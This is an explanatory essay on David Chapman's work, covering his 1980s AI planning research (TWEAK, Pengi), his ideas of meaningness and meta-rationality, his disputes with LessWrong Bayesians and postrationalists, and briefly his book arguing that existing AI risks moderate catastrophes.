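# David Chapman on meaning, meta-rationality and AI

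## Who is David Chapman, and what does he mean by "meaningness"?

David Chapman is a writer and former artificial intelligence researcher. In the 1980s he worked at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on programs that plan and act. Since then he has written, mostly on the web, about meaning, Buddhism and the limits of formal reasoning. His main site, Meaningness, is a partly finished online book about how people handle the uncertain meaning of events, purposes and lives. Vividness collects his essays on Vajrayana, a branch of Buddhism, and Buddhism for Vampires uses horror fiction to explore the same tradition. *Meta-rationality*, another unfinished web book, is about the informal judgement people need in order to use formal methods well, and includes much of his disagreement with the rationalists of the LessWrong forum. *Better without AI* (2023) argues that existing AI can cause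 catastrophe without becoming superintelligent.

Chapman's early programs and later essays address the same problem of how people or machines manage to act sensibly in a world that is not sorted into exact categories. He first encountered it as an engineer.

### Planning and its limits

A planner is a program that takes a description of the world, a list of available actions and a set of goals, and works out which actions to perform and in what order. In *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, Chapman (1985) recounts that he wanted a planner as a component for something else, so he tried to copy NOAH, which Earl Sacerdoti had published in 1975. After four readings and three misconceived attempts, he had "a planner that worked, but no idea why". He then simplified the method until he could prove things about it. The result was a program called TWEAK, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published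 a version of the work in 1987.

Conjunctive goals are several goals that must all hold at the end, and achieving one can undo another. The standard example has three blocks, with C on top of A, and A and B on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Only one block can move at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. If B is put on C first, A is stuck at the bottom of the pile. If C is moved off A and A is put on B first, B cannot move because A is on top of it.

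TWEAK starts with the two obvious steps, "put A on B" and "put B on C", and leaves their order open. The first step would cover B, which must be clear for the second, so TWEAK adds a constraint that B moves before A. A still has C on top of it, so TWEAK adds a third step that moves C to the table. Putting B on C would cover C, which must be clear before it can move, so TWEAK adds a second constraint that C moves first. The finished plan is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. TWEAK reached it by adding constraints one at a time, without having to reorder a complete sequence.

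This matters because the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of steps. Three steps have 6 possible orders, ten have 3,628,800, and twenty have about 2.4 billion billion. Requiring one step to come before another halves the count, but a large, partly ordered plan still stands for a vast number of complete ones, and the planner has to determine what is true in all of them. Chapman's central theorem, the "modal truth criterion", makes this possible without listing them. A fact is certain at a given point in the plan if two conditions hold. First, some step or starting condition that certainly comes earlier makes it true. Second, for every step that might come before that point and undo the fact, another step that certainly falls in between makes it true again. Chapman called the step that undoes the fact a clobberer and the step that restores it a white knight. For a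 plan of *n* steps, the check takes on the order of *n*³ operations, or roughly a thousand for ten steps. Chapman used the criterion to prove that any plan TWEAK returns will work, and that TWEAK will find a plan whenever one exists.

The planner may, however, search forever when no plan exists. Chapman showed that one can write any Turing machine (the standard idealised computer, with an endless tape) as a planning problem that has a solution exactly when the machine halts. No program can decide in general whether such machines halt, so no planner can always tell whether a plan exists. That proof needs an infinite list of starting facts to describe the tape. A second theorem gives the same result with a finite list, provided an action's effects can depend on the situation, as when an action adds one to a counter's current value.

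The third result concerns speed, and it was the one that mattered for real tasks. TWEAK's actions have fixed effects, all written out in advance, so they cannot express that moving a block to another room also moves whatever sits on it. Nor can they express that a block D has room for only two others. Suppose three steps each put something on D, in no set order. No single step prevents another, but any two prevent the third, and a criterion that examines one possible clobberer at a time will miss this. Chapman wrote that without effects that depend on the situation, TWEAK was "almost useless as a real-world planner". But he proved that allowing such effects makes it NP-hard to decide whether a fact is certain in a partly ordered plan, which means the problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as they grow.

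Later work clarified these theorems and made the third somewhat less discouraging. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, settled a question Chapman had left open. With a finite starting list but infinitely many possible names for objects, planning is still undecidable if actions can make facts false, as TWEAK's can. With finitely many names and no function symbols (the notation that lets a description build new objects out of old ones), it is decidable, though it takes an enormous amount of computation in the worst case. They also found that conditional effects, which Chapman had blamed for much of the difficulty, make it harder to check a partially ordered plan but not to determine whether a plan exists. All of these are worst-case results. Chapman suspected that ordinary tasks would also be hard, but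 he called that an empirical matter.

He ends his own report with some doubt about the whole enterprise. He argued that if any computation can be recast as a planning problem, then "the planning problem" is no more a single problem than "the computation problem" would be. People seemed to him to improvise, doing something easy and fixing it when it fails.

### A penguin without a plan

Chapman pursued improvisation with Philip Agre, a colleague at the MIT laboratory. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) described a program that played a commercial video game without an explicit model of the game's world. In the game, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. The penguin and bees can both kick blocks, and a sliding block kills whatever it hits (Agre and Chapman, quoted in Spector's lecture notes, *Situated Activity*).

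A conventional program would give every object a name, such as BEE-34 or block-213, record its position, and reason over the list. Pengi instead represented things by their current role for the penguin, such as "the-bee-I-am-chasing". Different bees could fill that role at different times, and Pengi did not need to identify each one. Agre and Chapman called this deictic representation, after the linguists' term for words like "here" and "that one".

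*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) illustrates the difference with a situation in which the penguin needs to hit a bee, but no ice cube lines up with it. One cube would line up if it slid to the right and stopped against a second cube. Pengi's visual system looks for that arrangement and marks the two as "the-projectile-cube" and "the-stop-cube". The penguin walks to the left of the projectile, kicks it, walks round to the top and kicks it again, this time at the bee.

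A planner might produce the same four actions. It would make the final kick because the kick is step four, and before each step it would have to check that the bees and cubes had not moved. Pengi makes the final kick because its visual system now finds a cube next to the penguin and in line with a bee. The earlier steps don't affect the decision. If the bee moves away halfway through, Pengi has no plan to repair and responds to the new arrangement. Researchers call this approach situated action, in which an agent decides what to do from its current circumstances and uses plans, if at all, as one aid among several.

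Agre and Chapman reported that Pengi, which was only partly built, played "a pretty decent game" but regularly did silly things in situations they had not yet wired it for. They gave no scores, so Pengi shows only that fast, purposeful behaviour that looks planned can come from simple circuitry and well-directed perception. They wrote that many other activities do require plans.

Planning researchers doubted that the approach would scale. In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg (1989) argued that a system which looks up its action from its current sensor readings needs a table whose size must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of its world. Thirty yes-or-no sensors already give more than a billion combinations. Ginsberg was willing to ignore the computation needed to build the table beforehand, but he objected that it would be too large to store, so an agent has to observe its situation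 and reason about it before acting. He counted Agre and Chapman among those who would accept an approximate table.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that Ginsberg's argument covers arbitrary functions and would equally prove vision impossible, since an image has a great many pixels. Real activity has structure that a designer can exploit. Chapman took Ginsberg's example, stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", and in one day wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack it is shown. His demonstration used 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways, and a circuit of 152 logic gates. Blockhead marks the bottom block of the model stack, finds another block with the same letter, moves anything on top of that block to the table, puts the block in place and repeats the process for the next block up. It never records which blocks it cleared away, because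 their identity doesn't affect the task.

Chapman had the stronger argument about the size of the table. A tiny circuit can act correctly in an astronomical number of situations if most of the differences between them do not matter. Blockhead's visual system also made the task easier by reading the simulation's data directly instead of processing an image. But somebody has to find out which differences matter, and Chapman did that for Blockhead before the program ran. Ginsberg's demand for some thinking on the spot still has force for a task that nobody has analysed in advance. Chapman conceded much of this. He wrote that the best criticisms of Pengi were that it worked in only one domain, did not improve with practice, and could not detect certain kinds of novelty. He hoped that learning would fix all three.

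Agre and Chapman proposed that a plan is less like a program and more like directions from a friend. Agre gave three people who did not know his part of Boston a one-sentence route to the subway, about three blocks away. The sentence left out a detour round a fence, a tempting parking lot and the fact that one street had no sign, but all three people arrived. Three walkers prove little, but the example illustrates the proposal: the vague directions worked because the walkers could figure out the rest from the streets around them. Chapman (1990) took the idea further in a doctoral thesis about Sonja, a program that could use a person's instructions while it played a game. A lightly revised version appeared as the book *Vision, Instruction, and Action* in 1991.

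### Nebulosity and pattern

Chapman's account of meaning is much like the example of the directions to the subway. Meaningness' *Preview* starts by observing that meanings shift, resist focus, and come and go, and that people disagree about them. Chapman calls this vague and changeable quality nebulosity. Meanings also have some regularity, which he calls pattern, so people can recognise them, talk about them and mostly rely on them. "Meaningness" is his word for the two together, the mixture of meaningfulness and meaninglessness that people find in practice.

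He thinks people go wrong by refusing one half of the mixture. Eternalism is the stance that everything has a fixed, definite meaning, whether supplied by God, Fate or Reason. It attracts people because it offers certainty about what to do, but they have to work harder and harder to explain away earthquakes and other things that just happen. Nihilism is the stance that nothing really means anything. Nihilists are right that no cosmic plan exists, but they have to explain away meanings that are obvious to everyone. Chapman thinks this takes a good deal of misapplied intelligence and tends to end in rage or depression.

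Chapman thinks eternalism and nihilism, though apparent opposites, share the mistaken assumption that a meaning must be perfectly definite to be real. Eternalists conclude that meanings must be definite, and nihilists conclude that there are none. In a recorded conversation with the writer Andrew Conner, Chapman traces the assumption to Plato, for whom an actual salt shaker was a poor copy of a perfect one. He calls eternalism and nihilism "stances", meaning basic and often momentary attitudes, and says people commonly flip between the two several times within a few minutes. He does not claim that many people hold the assumption as a theory.

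His alternative is the complete stance, which accepts both nebulosity and pattern, so that meaning is real but never perfectly definite. Meaningness gives some everyday examples. When a bus leaves two minutes late and nothing follows from it, that is meaningless, and only someone committed to a theory would say otherwise. In another example, you catch the eye of an attractive stranger on a busy pavement, and you both look back after walking on. Someone in the grip of eternalism may decide that the two of you were meant to meet, and then feel bound to live up to that destiny. Someone in a nihilist mood will say that it was only hormones. Chapman thinks the glance plainly meant something, and that an attentive bystander could have seen as much. But what it meant is not yet settled, and no hidden fact about the cosmos or either person's mind would settle it, because it depends partly on what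 the two of you do next.

Agreeing with this is easier than changing one's habits. According to Meaningness, people absorb the confused stances from their culture as habits of thought, feeling and action. Getting out of them means repeatedly noticing how one pretends not to see nebulosity, which "takes years". In return, Chapman promises curiosity, playfulness, confidence and ease with ethical questions, a list he admits sounds like advertising. He recommends trying his methods with open-minded scepticism, but he offers no evidence beyond experience that they work.

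Chapman's account of how people outgrow rigid systems owes a good deal to Robert Kegan, a developmental psychologist whose books *The Evolving Self* (1982) and *In Over Our Heads* (1994) describe five stages of growth, the last three of which are relevant here. At stage three, relationships and other people's expectations largely define who a person is. At stage four, the person lives by a system of principles, perhaps a profession, an ideology or a scientific method, and can judge relationships by it. At stage five, the person can look at the system from outside and see where it helps and where it doesn't. Chapman calls this ability fluidity, which means using systems of thought or social rules without being bound to any one of them. Fluidity is the complete stance applied to systems, since a fluid person expects a system to have both real pattern and limits.

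Chapman's interest in developmental stages goes back to his MIT days. In a 1986 paper, available on Meaningness, he and Agre argued that abstract reasoning appears late in human development because it grows out of concrete activity. The stage scheme can make argument awkward, because anyone who defends a system on its merits will look, to someone who accepts the scheme, like a person who has not yet got past that system.

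### Is it just subjective purpose?

Readers on LessWrong have complained that they cannot tell what Chapman means by "meaning". In *What is "Meaningness"*, a published dialogue, Gordon Seidoh Worley tried to explain it to a forum member called SpectrumDT. Worley's short answer is that "meaning" is roughly purpose, which covers why things matter and what a person is oriented towards. SpectrumDT replied that purposes seem "just as subjective as preferences regarding food, music, and the like". If so, all meanings would be subjective, a view Chapman rejects.

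Worley answered that purpose is subjective but not *only* subjective, because evolution and circumstance shape what people care about. Nobody decides to like sugar, for example. SpectrumDT objected that by this standard even taste in food is not purely subjective, and asked what would be. Worley replied, "Nothing". But then saying that purpose is not purely subjective does not distinguish it from anything else. A nihilist could also accept the evolutionary explanation and take it as a reason to call our goals meaningless. The explanation was Worley's own addition, and he was unsure whether Chapman would endorse it.

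Chapman's own answer, which Worley quotes, compares meaning to a rainbow. A rainbow is a physical phenomenon that requires sun, droplets and an observer, but it is not an object in any one place. Meanings are likewise interactions between people and circumstances, and reasonable observers mostly agree about them. The analogy works well for the glance on the pavement. It may not work as well for the questions that drive people to eternalism or nihilism, such as whether a life has been worthwhile, because reasonable observers often disagree about those. Chapman can say that those meanings are more nebulous, but SpectrumDT could fairly reply that those are the questions people needed help with.

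Worley worried instead that theory alone brings very few people to the complete stance. As far as he knew, it had not brought Chapman there either, and both men had reached it through Buddhism. Chapman has since conceded something close to this, telling Conner that the practices in Meaningness were "not very well worked out" and that only about a tenth of the book is on the web.

### Vividness and the quarrel with "Consensus Buddhism"

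The practices he had in mind come from Vajrayana, or tantric Buddhism, which flourished mainly in Tibet and the Himalayas. Vajrayana tries to work with desire and the senses, whereas much Buddhist teaching counsels detachment from them. In Vividness' *The electricity of liberated perception*, Chapman presents Vajrayana as one way to relax the compulsion to fit "objects, experiences, people, and ourselves into fixed categories". This is very nearly a religious version of the complete stance, and he describes Meaningness as a non-religious approach to some of the same concerns. The vocabulary overlaps too. "Eternalism" is a Buddhist term, and nebulosity and pattern closely parallel the traditional pair of emptiness and form.

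Few Westerners encountered this kind of Buddhism because, Chapman argues in Vividness, what he calls "Consensus Buddhism" politically dominated American Buddhism from about 1985 to 2015. He describes it as simple meditation, modern liberal morality, minimal doctrine and general niceness, and says it blended New Age spirituality with simplified Buddhisms that Asian teachers had devised for export in the 1950s. He thinks it prospered because it addressed the problems of meaning that left-leaning Baby Boomers had. He accuses its leaders of trying to subordinate or extinguish every other form of Buddhism, and of almost completely suppressing modern Vajrayana. As evidence of their intentions, he cites *One Dharma*, in which the meditation teacher Joseph Goldstein describes a single emerging Western Buddhism, and an open letter from a conference of Western Buddhist teachers.

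Two manifestos are evidence of what some leaders wanted, but they don't establish that those leaders caused Vajrayana's absence. Chapman is also not neutral, since he favours the losing side. Tibetan Buddhism was visible in those years, and the Dalai Lama won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1989, although Chapman's complaint is about modernised Vajrayana, not the traditional kind. Elsewhere on the same site, he gives a milder explanation, that most teachers never updated Vajrayana for present conditions and "a series of historical accidents" left it mainly unavailable. If few people had translated Vajrayana into modern terms, it might have stayed small without anyone suppressing it.

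His criticism of what the Consensus taught does not depend on that history. In *Consensus Buddhism and Mindful Mayo*, an interview with the podcast Buddhist Geeks, Chapman named five of the Consensus's principles: inclusivity, individualism, egalitarianism, niceness and mindfulness. He considers all five good in themselves, but he argued that they became a problem when teachers made them universal and absolute, which Meaningness calls eternalism.

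## What does Chapman think LessWrong rationalism gets wrong?

Chapman thinks the LessWrong rationalists took something good, probability theory, and treated it as universal. He makes a similar complaint about Consensus Buddhism. LessWrong is a web forum that grew out of the Sequences, a long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky about how to think more accurately. Many of its members called themselves Bayesians, after Bayes' theorem, a formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence.

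### Pop Bayesianism

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H), the prior, is how probable the hypothesis was before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(E) is how probable the evidence was overall. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease. A test detects 9 of the 10 but also gives false alarms for 99 of the 990 healthy people. Of the 108 people who test positive, 9 are ill, so a positive result raises the probability of disease from 1% to about 8%.

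Writing on Meaningness in 2013, Chapman accepted the arithmetic and agreed that everyone should learn probability, preferably by counting cases. But he was startled by a video in which Julia Galef, a prominent advocate of Bayesian thinking, explained how Bayes' rule had changed her mind about things. Galef acknowledged that occasions for using the formula are rare. As Chapman heard it, the remaining advice was not to be too sure of your beliefs and to become less sure when the evidence goes against them. He thought that was common sense, and he wondered whether the movement's leaders were using the formula to "intimidate lesser minds" into accepting it. He called this "pop Bayesianism".

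Chapman didn't think LessWrong rationalism was very harmful. He gave it 2 out of 10 on a joking scale of dangerous ideas, compared with 8 for "All Is One". He worried that people would become overconfident because they believed mathematics supported their opinions. The only evidence he offered was his impression that Bayesians he met online were often sure of unlikely things. He also classed the movement as eternalism without a god, because its followers seemed to him to hope for salvation through Rationality.

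Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many rationalists read, replied in *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"* (2013) that fewer people have this common sense than Chapman supposed. He recalled a medical school discussion about a patient who had made some faintly suicidal remarks. Alexander thought the man was in no immediate danger, but another student said that any chance at all was reason to commit him. When Alexander pointed out that there was also some chance the student would shoot himself, the student laughed and repeated that they had to be totally certain. Alexander concluded that people handle uncertainty well on familiar ground but badly elsewhere, for instance in politics, religion and charity, and that an explicit theory helps there. Putting numbers on beliefs also lets people calibrate them, since someone who is right about only half of the things they call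 90% certain can learn to say a lower number.

Chapman answered in the comments that people who talk as if they were certain may not think that way. Someone who believes that saturated fat causes heart disease "because it is true" may just mean that scientists say so and are usually reliable. He thought Bayesianism was "extremely limited" as an account of good thinking, but not wrong. Nobody practices it if it means always applying Bayes' rule, and hardly anyone objects to it if it means paying attention to evidence. His charitable reading doesn't fit the medical student, though, who was ready to lock a man up because of the mistake. As for how common such mistakes are, Alexander himself called the answer "ambiguous".

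Tyrrell McAllister's *What Bayesianism taught me* (2013) gave a better reply to the charge of dressed-up common sense. It lists consequences of the formula that people often get wrong. One is that you can't expect future evidence to move you in a particular direction. In the disease example, a positive test raises the probability from 1% to about 8%, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.1%. Negative results are much more frequent, and the average of the two probabilities, weighted by how often each result occurs, is exactly 1%. So anyone who runs a test expecting to end up more confident has made a mistake. By the same reasoning, if finding something would support a hypothesis, failing to find it must count against the hypothesis at least slightly.

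McAllister's readers were less happy with another item, the claim that anecdotes are evidence. Several pointed out that people repeat the anecdotes that suit them, so the correct adjustment may be too small to notice. You have to know how an anecdote reached you before you can use the formula on it, and you can't get that from the formula.

### "How To Think Real Good"

Chapman made this gap his main argument. When some LessWrong members asked what he would put in Bayesianism's place, he answered "all of human intellectual effort" in *Thinking about thinking*, a 2013 Meaningness post better known as "How To Think Real Good".

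Before applying Bayes' rule, people have to decide what the hypotheses are and what would count as evidence. Suppose you want to know what causes manic depression. It is logically possible that one particular grain of sand, somewhere in the universe, is entirely responsible, and the same is true of every other grain. Nobody tests or even lists these hypotheses. People rule out sand without thinking about it because of what they already know about sand and illness.

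They also need a vocabulary. Chapman thinks a theory of manic depression described only in terms of emotions would probably fail because a word like "sadness" lumps together too many different things. A theory that included the voltage of every neuron would fail because it would make billions of distinctions that don't matter. A good formulation makes the distinctions that the solution needs and leaves out most others, and Chapman says finding one is often most of the work of solving a problem.

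He saw this happen in drug research in the early 1990s. Many drugs work by fitting into a slot in a protein, so their effect depends on the molecule's shape. Chemists, however, described molecules by which atoms were bonded to which, and their predictions were poor. One academic group represented shape by dividing space into small cubes and recording which ones the molecule filled. But a grid fine enough to capture the shape had so many cubes that the statistical method fitted chance patterns in the data, and most of the cubes were far from the molecule's surface. Chapman's colleague Ajay Jain instead measured the distance from each of several fixed points to the nearest part of the surface. This method worked much better because every number described the molecule's shape.

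Chapman knows of no general procedure that would have led Jain there. His rules of thumb are to work through specific examples first, solve a simplified version, and learn a little about many kinds of mathematics so that you recognise when one applies. He adds that his planner TWEAK solved a problem of rational action that involved no probabilities. He also says that during the year it took him, he couldn't usefully have put numbers on his doubts about whether a solution existed. That last claim seems too strong. A rough estimate of his chances might have helped him decide whether to carry on, although it wouldn't have helped him think of trying modal logic.

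### Boxes with unknown odds

Chapman put a more technical case to LessWrong's own readers in *Probability, knowledge, and meta-probability* (2013). He describes three boxes that each take a dollar coin and return either two dollars or nothing. Each box contains a wheel with 100 holes, and the number of open holes sets the odds. A brown box has 45 open holes. Two green boxes look identical, but one has 90 open holes and the other has none. A player pulls one of the three boxes out of a sack and receives 100 coins to gamble or keep.

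If you have drawn the brown box, each coin returns 90 cents on average, so you should keep your money. If you have drawn a green box, your first coin also has a 45% chance of paying, because you are equally likely to have the 90% box and the 0% box. But you should gamble with a green box, since a single payout proves that you have the 90% box, and each coin after that returns $1.80 on average.

Chapman left it as an exercise to work out how many failures to accept before giving up. If you can gamble only the original 100 coins, the answer is two. After one failure, the chance that you have the good box falls from 1/2 to 1/11, but a second coin is still worth risking because a payout would make about $78 of further profit possible. After two failures, the chance is 1/101, and a third coin would lose about 29 cents on average. If you follow this rule, you end up with about $139 on average from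 a green box, compared with $100 for leaving the brown one alone.

So knowing the 45% is not enough to decide what to do. Chapman's remedy, borrowed from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, was to assign a probability to each possible value of the odds, which he called meta-probability. For the brown box, all the probability is on 0.45. For a green box, half is on 0 and half on 0.9. He then added a blue box with anywhere from 0 to 90 holes open, chosen at random. Its first coin also has a 45% chance of paying. If each number of holes is equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule raises the estimate for the next coin to about 60% after one payout and lowers it to about 32% after one failure.

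One reader, Jeremy Salwen, objected that ordinary probability solves the puzzle if you compare whole strategies. He reduced it to two coins and a green box. Keeping both coins leaves you with $2, and gambling both regardless of the first result leaves you with $1.80 on average. If you gamble one coin, and the other only if the first pays, you have a 40.5% chance of ending with $4, a 4.5% chance of $2 and a 55% chance of $1, which averages $2.26. Chapman agreed, and said he had chosen an example that standard decision theory could handle. He also agreed with another commenter that you can't work out from the 45% alone how to revise your estimate after the first coin. You have to remember which colour of box you drew, or keep the whole spread of possible odds.

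In a follow-up post, Chapman described a harder case, a sealed black box carved with runes, about which you know nothing. You could again spread your prior evenly over the possible odds, but you don't know that this box's odds were chosen evenly, as you do for the blue box. Chapman suggested that you would therefore need probabilities for your meta-probabilities, and so on without end. The odds of winning $2 may also be the wrong thing to ask about, since the box might do anything, including jab you with a poison dart.

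The endless regress is less of a problem than Chapman made it sound, because anyone who has a distribution over distributions can average it into a single one. The dart is a more serious problem. A prior assigns probabilities to a list of possibilities, and here you don't have such a list. Some readers proposed assigning some probability to the familiar things that boxes do and the rest to "something else". That is sensible, but "something else" has no description, so you can't work out what you would lose if it happened. Another reader mentioned the standard theoretical answer, a prior over every hypothesis that a computer program can express, but no computer can calculate that prior.

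### A law or a tool?

In 2018 Chapman and Galef argued on Twitter about what rationalists believe. Chapman said a rationalism claims there is "one weird trick" to correct thinking, which guarantees the best result. Galef replied that she believed there was one correct model in theory, but that no single rule could approximate it in practice. Yudkowsky discussed the exchange in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018).

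Yudkowsky compared ideal reasoning to the shortest path through a maze. A walker who doesn't know that path may do best to keep one hand on the left wall, and would be unwise to abandon the rule halfway because another turning looked promising. The shortest path still exists, and comparing it with the walker's route shows how much the route could be improved. He regards Bayes' rule as a law in this sense. No other way of updating on the evidence has a higher expected score, just as no heat engine can be more efficient than the Carnot cycle, a theoretical limit that no real engine reaches. People can use whatever statistical tools they like, but the law still limits how well they can do.

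This is a good answer to the charge that rationalists expect people to calculate with Bayes' rule all day, but it doesn't help with the grains of sand. A maze has a shortest path only once the walls are in place, and that path is the best one only if distance is what you care about. Yudkowsky grants that a person in a wheelchair may need a longer route without stairs. Bayes' rule likewise gives the best update for a given set of hypotheses, and Chapman was asking where the set comes from. Yudkowsky suspects that undiscovered laws govern that choice too, while Chapman thinks there are none to discover. This is a real disagreement, and neither has shown that he is right. *Against strong bayesianism*, a LessWrong post, separates the "weak" view that Bayesian methods are very often the right tool from the "strong" view, which Chapman disputes, that they are the single correct way to do science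 and inductive inference.

Other parts of the disagreement come from different uses of the word "rationality". On LessWrong it means any thinking that reliably finds the truth and achieves goals. Meaningness' *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives* reserves it for systematic, formal methods, such as logic, statistics or even a company's written rules. Chapman accepts that being rational is better than being irrational, and that people should use systematic methods where they are appropriate. He denies that such methods are ever enough alone, that any fixed criterion defines rationality, or that a master method guarantees the best result. A LessWrong member could agree that formal methods are never enough and still say that rationality is enough, because LessWrong's definition includes good judgement about methods.

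### In the Cells of the Eggplant

Chapman calls that judgement meta-rationality, and it is the subject of his Meaningness web book, *In the Cells of the Eggplant*. The book deals with what he calls the "eggplant-sized world" of ordinary things, which have no exact boundaries. It defines rationalism as any belief system that exaggerates the power of rationality, usually by promising some guarantee. It defines reasonableness as thinking and acting in ways that make sense and are likely to work, without a formal method, and meta-rationality as working out how to use reasonable and rational methods in a particular situation. For example, frying an egg takes reasonableness, and running a statistical test takes rationality. Deciding whether that test suits the data, or whether you have asked a sensible question, takes meta-rationality.

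Meaningness' *The structure of The Eggplant* outlines five parts. In Part One, Chapman argues that rationalism fails because it ignores nebulosity. Part Two describes everyday reasonableness. Part Three explains why formal methods work when they do. Chapman thinks this is largely because people rearrange the world to suit them. Part Four is about meta-rationality, and Part Five applies it to cases such as the development of the transistor and the discovery that HIV causes AIDS.

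The second and third parts rely on ethnomethodology, the field study of how people reason in practice. Chapman and Agre had found it the most useful of the many disciplines they tried in the 1980s, when they spent a couple of years recording people doing ordinary things. In *The ethnomethodological flip*, on Meaningness, Chapman reverses the rationalist view that everyday reasoning is a poor approximation to formal reasoning. He sees formal reasoning as a specialised use of the everyday kind. He points out that much of the theory of rationality came from gambling and board games, whose designers had already removed everything vague, so he begins with making breakfast. Where philosophers ask how words can refer to objects at all, Chapman would ask what you can say over the phone so that someone sees which screws hold an engine's flywheel. That question has useful answers, though they don't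 provide a general theory of reference.

Meaningness' *Making meta-rationality available* describes an invented software team that argues for two weeks about which framework (a ready-made base for a program) to build on. One is the fastest, another is the most stable, and a third has the best support, but nobody can say which of these matters most. The team leader finally picks one with a random number generator. Chapman calls this a refusal to make a meta-rational judgement. The leader should have asked what this project needed and which advantages would matter to it.

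That may be unfair to the leader. If the frameworks were about equally good, picking at random was sensible, because another week of argument would have done more harm than a slightly worse choice. But somebody would still have had to judge that they were about equally good. A LessWrong rationalist would call that estimating the value of information and see nothing in it that goes beyond rationality.

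Many on LessWrong make this objection, saying that good rationalists already do what Chapman recommends. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who help run the site, said in a public discussion that his criticism isn't directed at LessWrong's kind of rationality and that he hadn't read the site. *How can we stop talking past each other when it comes to postrationality?* replied that he had earned 220 karma there, the points that members give one another's posts, which shows that he took part but not that he understood. Another member reported that the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops for the community, had replaced its class on Bayes' rule with a technique for resolving disagreements that often involves no probabilities. Even a member sympathetic to Chapman's side admitted that standard rationalist principles could justify every practical example he could think of.

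Chapman would agree with part of this. He holds that everyone who uses rational methods makes meta-rational choices, but usually by default and badly, because nobody taught them to notice that they are making them. If so, people who learn his vocabulary should choose better methods than people who don't. He has no evidence that they do, and he says the subject needs much more empirical study.

The book is also far from finished. By mid-2020 Chapman had completed two of the five parts. He has since published draft chapters from later parts in his newsletter, and was writing the software sections of Part Four around the start of 2025. In *Choosing a web framework, meta-rationally*, Chapman (2026) returned to the framework problem, using his own websites as a real case. He observed that programs that write code have led the software industry to value this sort of judgement, but that people in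 the industry call it "taste" and treat it as a mystery.

### The postrationalists

Some of Chapman's readers joined a loose network known as postrationalists, or postrats, who came through or near LessWrong and reject parts of what they found there. They discovered his work through the LessWrong arguments, reading groups and Twitter, among other routes. The Drossbucket blogger recalls in *Metarationality* (2017) clicking through some early pages about "nebulosity" and "eternalism", taking them for pop philosophy and leaving. The ideas made sense to them only later, when there were more concrete examples to start from. Others came through Buddhism or psychotherapy, often after trying to cure their own biases and finding that the obstacles were emotional.

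Postrationalists don't share a doctrine. Yudkowsky joked that they were "way too post to have a shared thesis". *Outline of Metarationality*, one LessWrong member's attempt to state a position, starts from epistemic circularity, the problem that you can't justify a way of judging beliefs without already relying on one. Chapman starts instead from the vagueness of the world. Qiaochu Yuan, a former mathematics student, describes a postrationalist as someone recovering from the all-consuming ideas of the rationalist community.

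Chapman calls his position meta-rationalism and distinguishes it from rejecting rationality. Meta-rationality means choosing and adapting rational methods, so it would be meaningless without them. The term "post-rationalism" suggests leaving those methods behind. An early promoter of both terms on LessWrong later said that promoting them had been a mistake, because they let people who had never learned to think systematically claim to have moved beyond systematic thinking.

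Chapman has also warned that people who lose faith in rationalism may fall into nihilism if they find nothing to replace it, which in Kegan's scheme leaves them stuck between stages four and five. He wants a "bridge", a way to teach people to use systems more flexibly before they lose trust in them. *Making meta-rationality available* describes the "floundering vertigo" people feel when rationality breaks down, and cites a study of promising mid-level executives who saw how their whole companies worked. They had assumed that somebody was coordinating everything, and found that nobody was. One called the experience "devastating". About half left line management to work on restructuring the organisation, which suggests that the shock can also be useful.

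The fullest case against the postrationalists is John David Pressman's *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), an unfinished draft. Pressman also left the rationalist community, but because he thought it wasn't rationalist enough. He sympathizes with the postrationalists' reasons for leaving. Yudkowsky had promised that rationality would help people win at life, but in competitive settings a winning method stops working once others copy it, and telling the truth can put people at a disadvantage. Pressman objects to what he sees as a bait and switch, in which postrationalists defend the modest claim that Bayesian methods are not a complete guide to thinking, then act as if they had shown that all knowledge is local and universal laws don't exist.

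Pressman's counterexample is from information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages. No method can shorten every possible record of coin flips without losing information. Eight flips can come out in 256 ways, but there are only 255 strings of ones and zeros shorter than eight digits, so at least two records would get the same code. Pressman thinks this holds in any universe worth considering. He adds that general principles save an enormous amount of effort. A table showing whether each 16-digit string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones takes up 136 kilobytes, while a program that computes the answers takes about 430 bytes. He calls people who treat a catalogue of local lore as the equal of such principles romantic rather than meta-rational.

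This is a strong argument against the view that all knowledge is local, but Chapman doesn't hold that view. He praises Newton's theory of gravity for applying equally to an apple and an asteroid. Pressman's argument works better against a passage where Chapman wonders whether sufficiently alien beings might have better ideas about mathematics than ours. The two men have similar views on how to think from day to day. Pressman recommends using formal systems within their domains, patching them where they fail, and otherwise relying on ordinary judgement, which he expects to be right far more often than chance but frequently wrong.

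## Why does Chapman say existing AI is already dangerous?

In *Better without AI*, Chapman (2023) argues that existing AI is already dangerous. Many LessWrong rationalists, by contrast, took up clear thinking because they feared that a future AI might wipe out humanity. Chapman published the book online in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

AI ethics researchers mostly studied how governments and companies use current software to treat people unfairly, often in ways that repeat old patterns of discrimination. AI safety researchers mostly studied how a much more powerful future system might kill everyone. Chapman takes both concerns seriously but thinks both groups neglected the disasters in between. He calls these "moderate apocalypses", meaning anything short of extinction "up to the scale of our history's worst wars and oppressions".

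He considers such disasters more likely than extinction, though one LessWrong reader who accepted his general premise wasn't sure about that. He also has a practical reason for concentrating on them. In *A one-bit future*, a late section of the book, he complains that stories about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) allow only two endings, one infinitely good and one infinitely bad. He thinks nobody can plan for either, and that people have a better chance of influencing a future that is partly good and partly bad.

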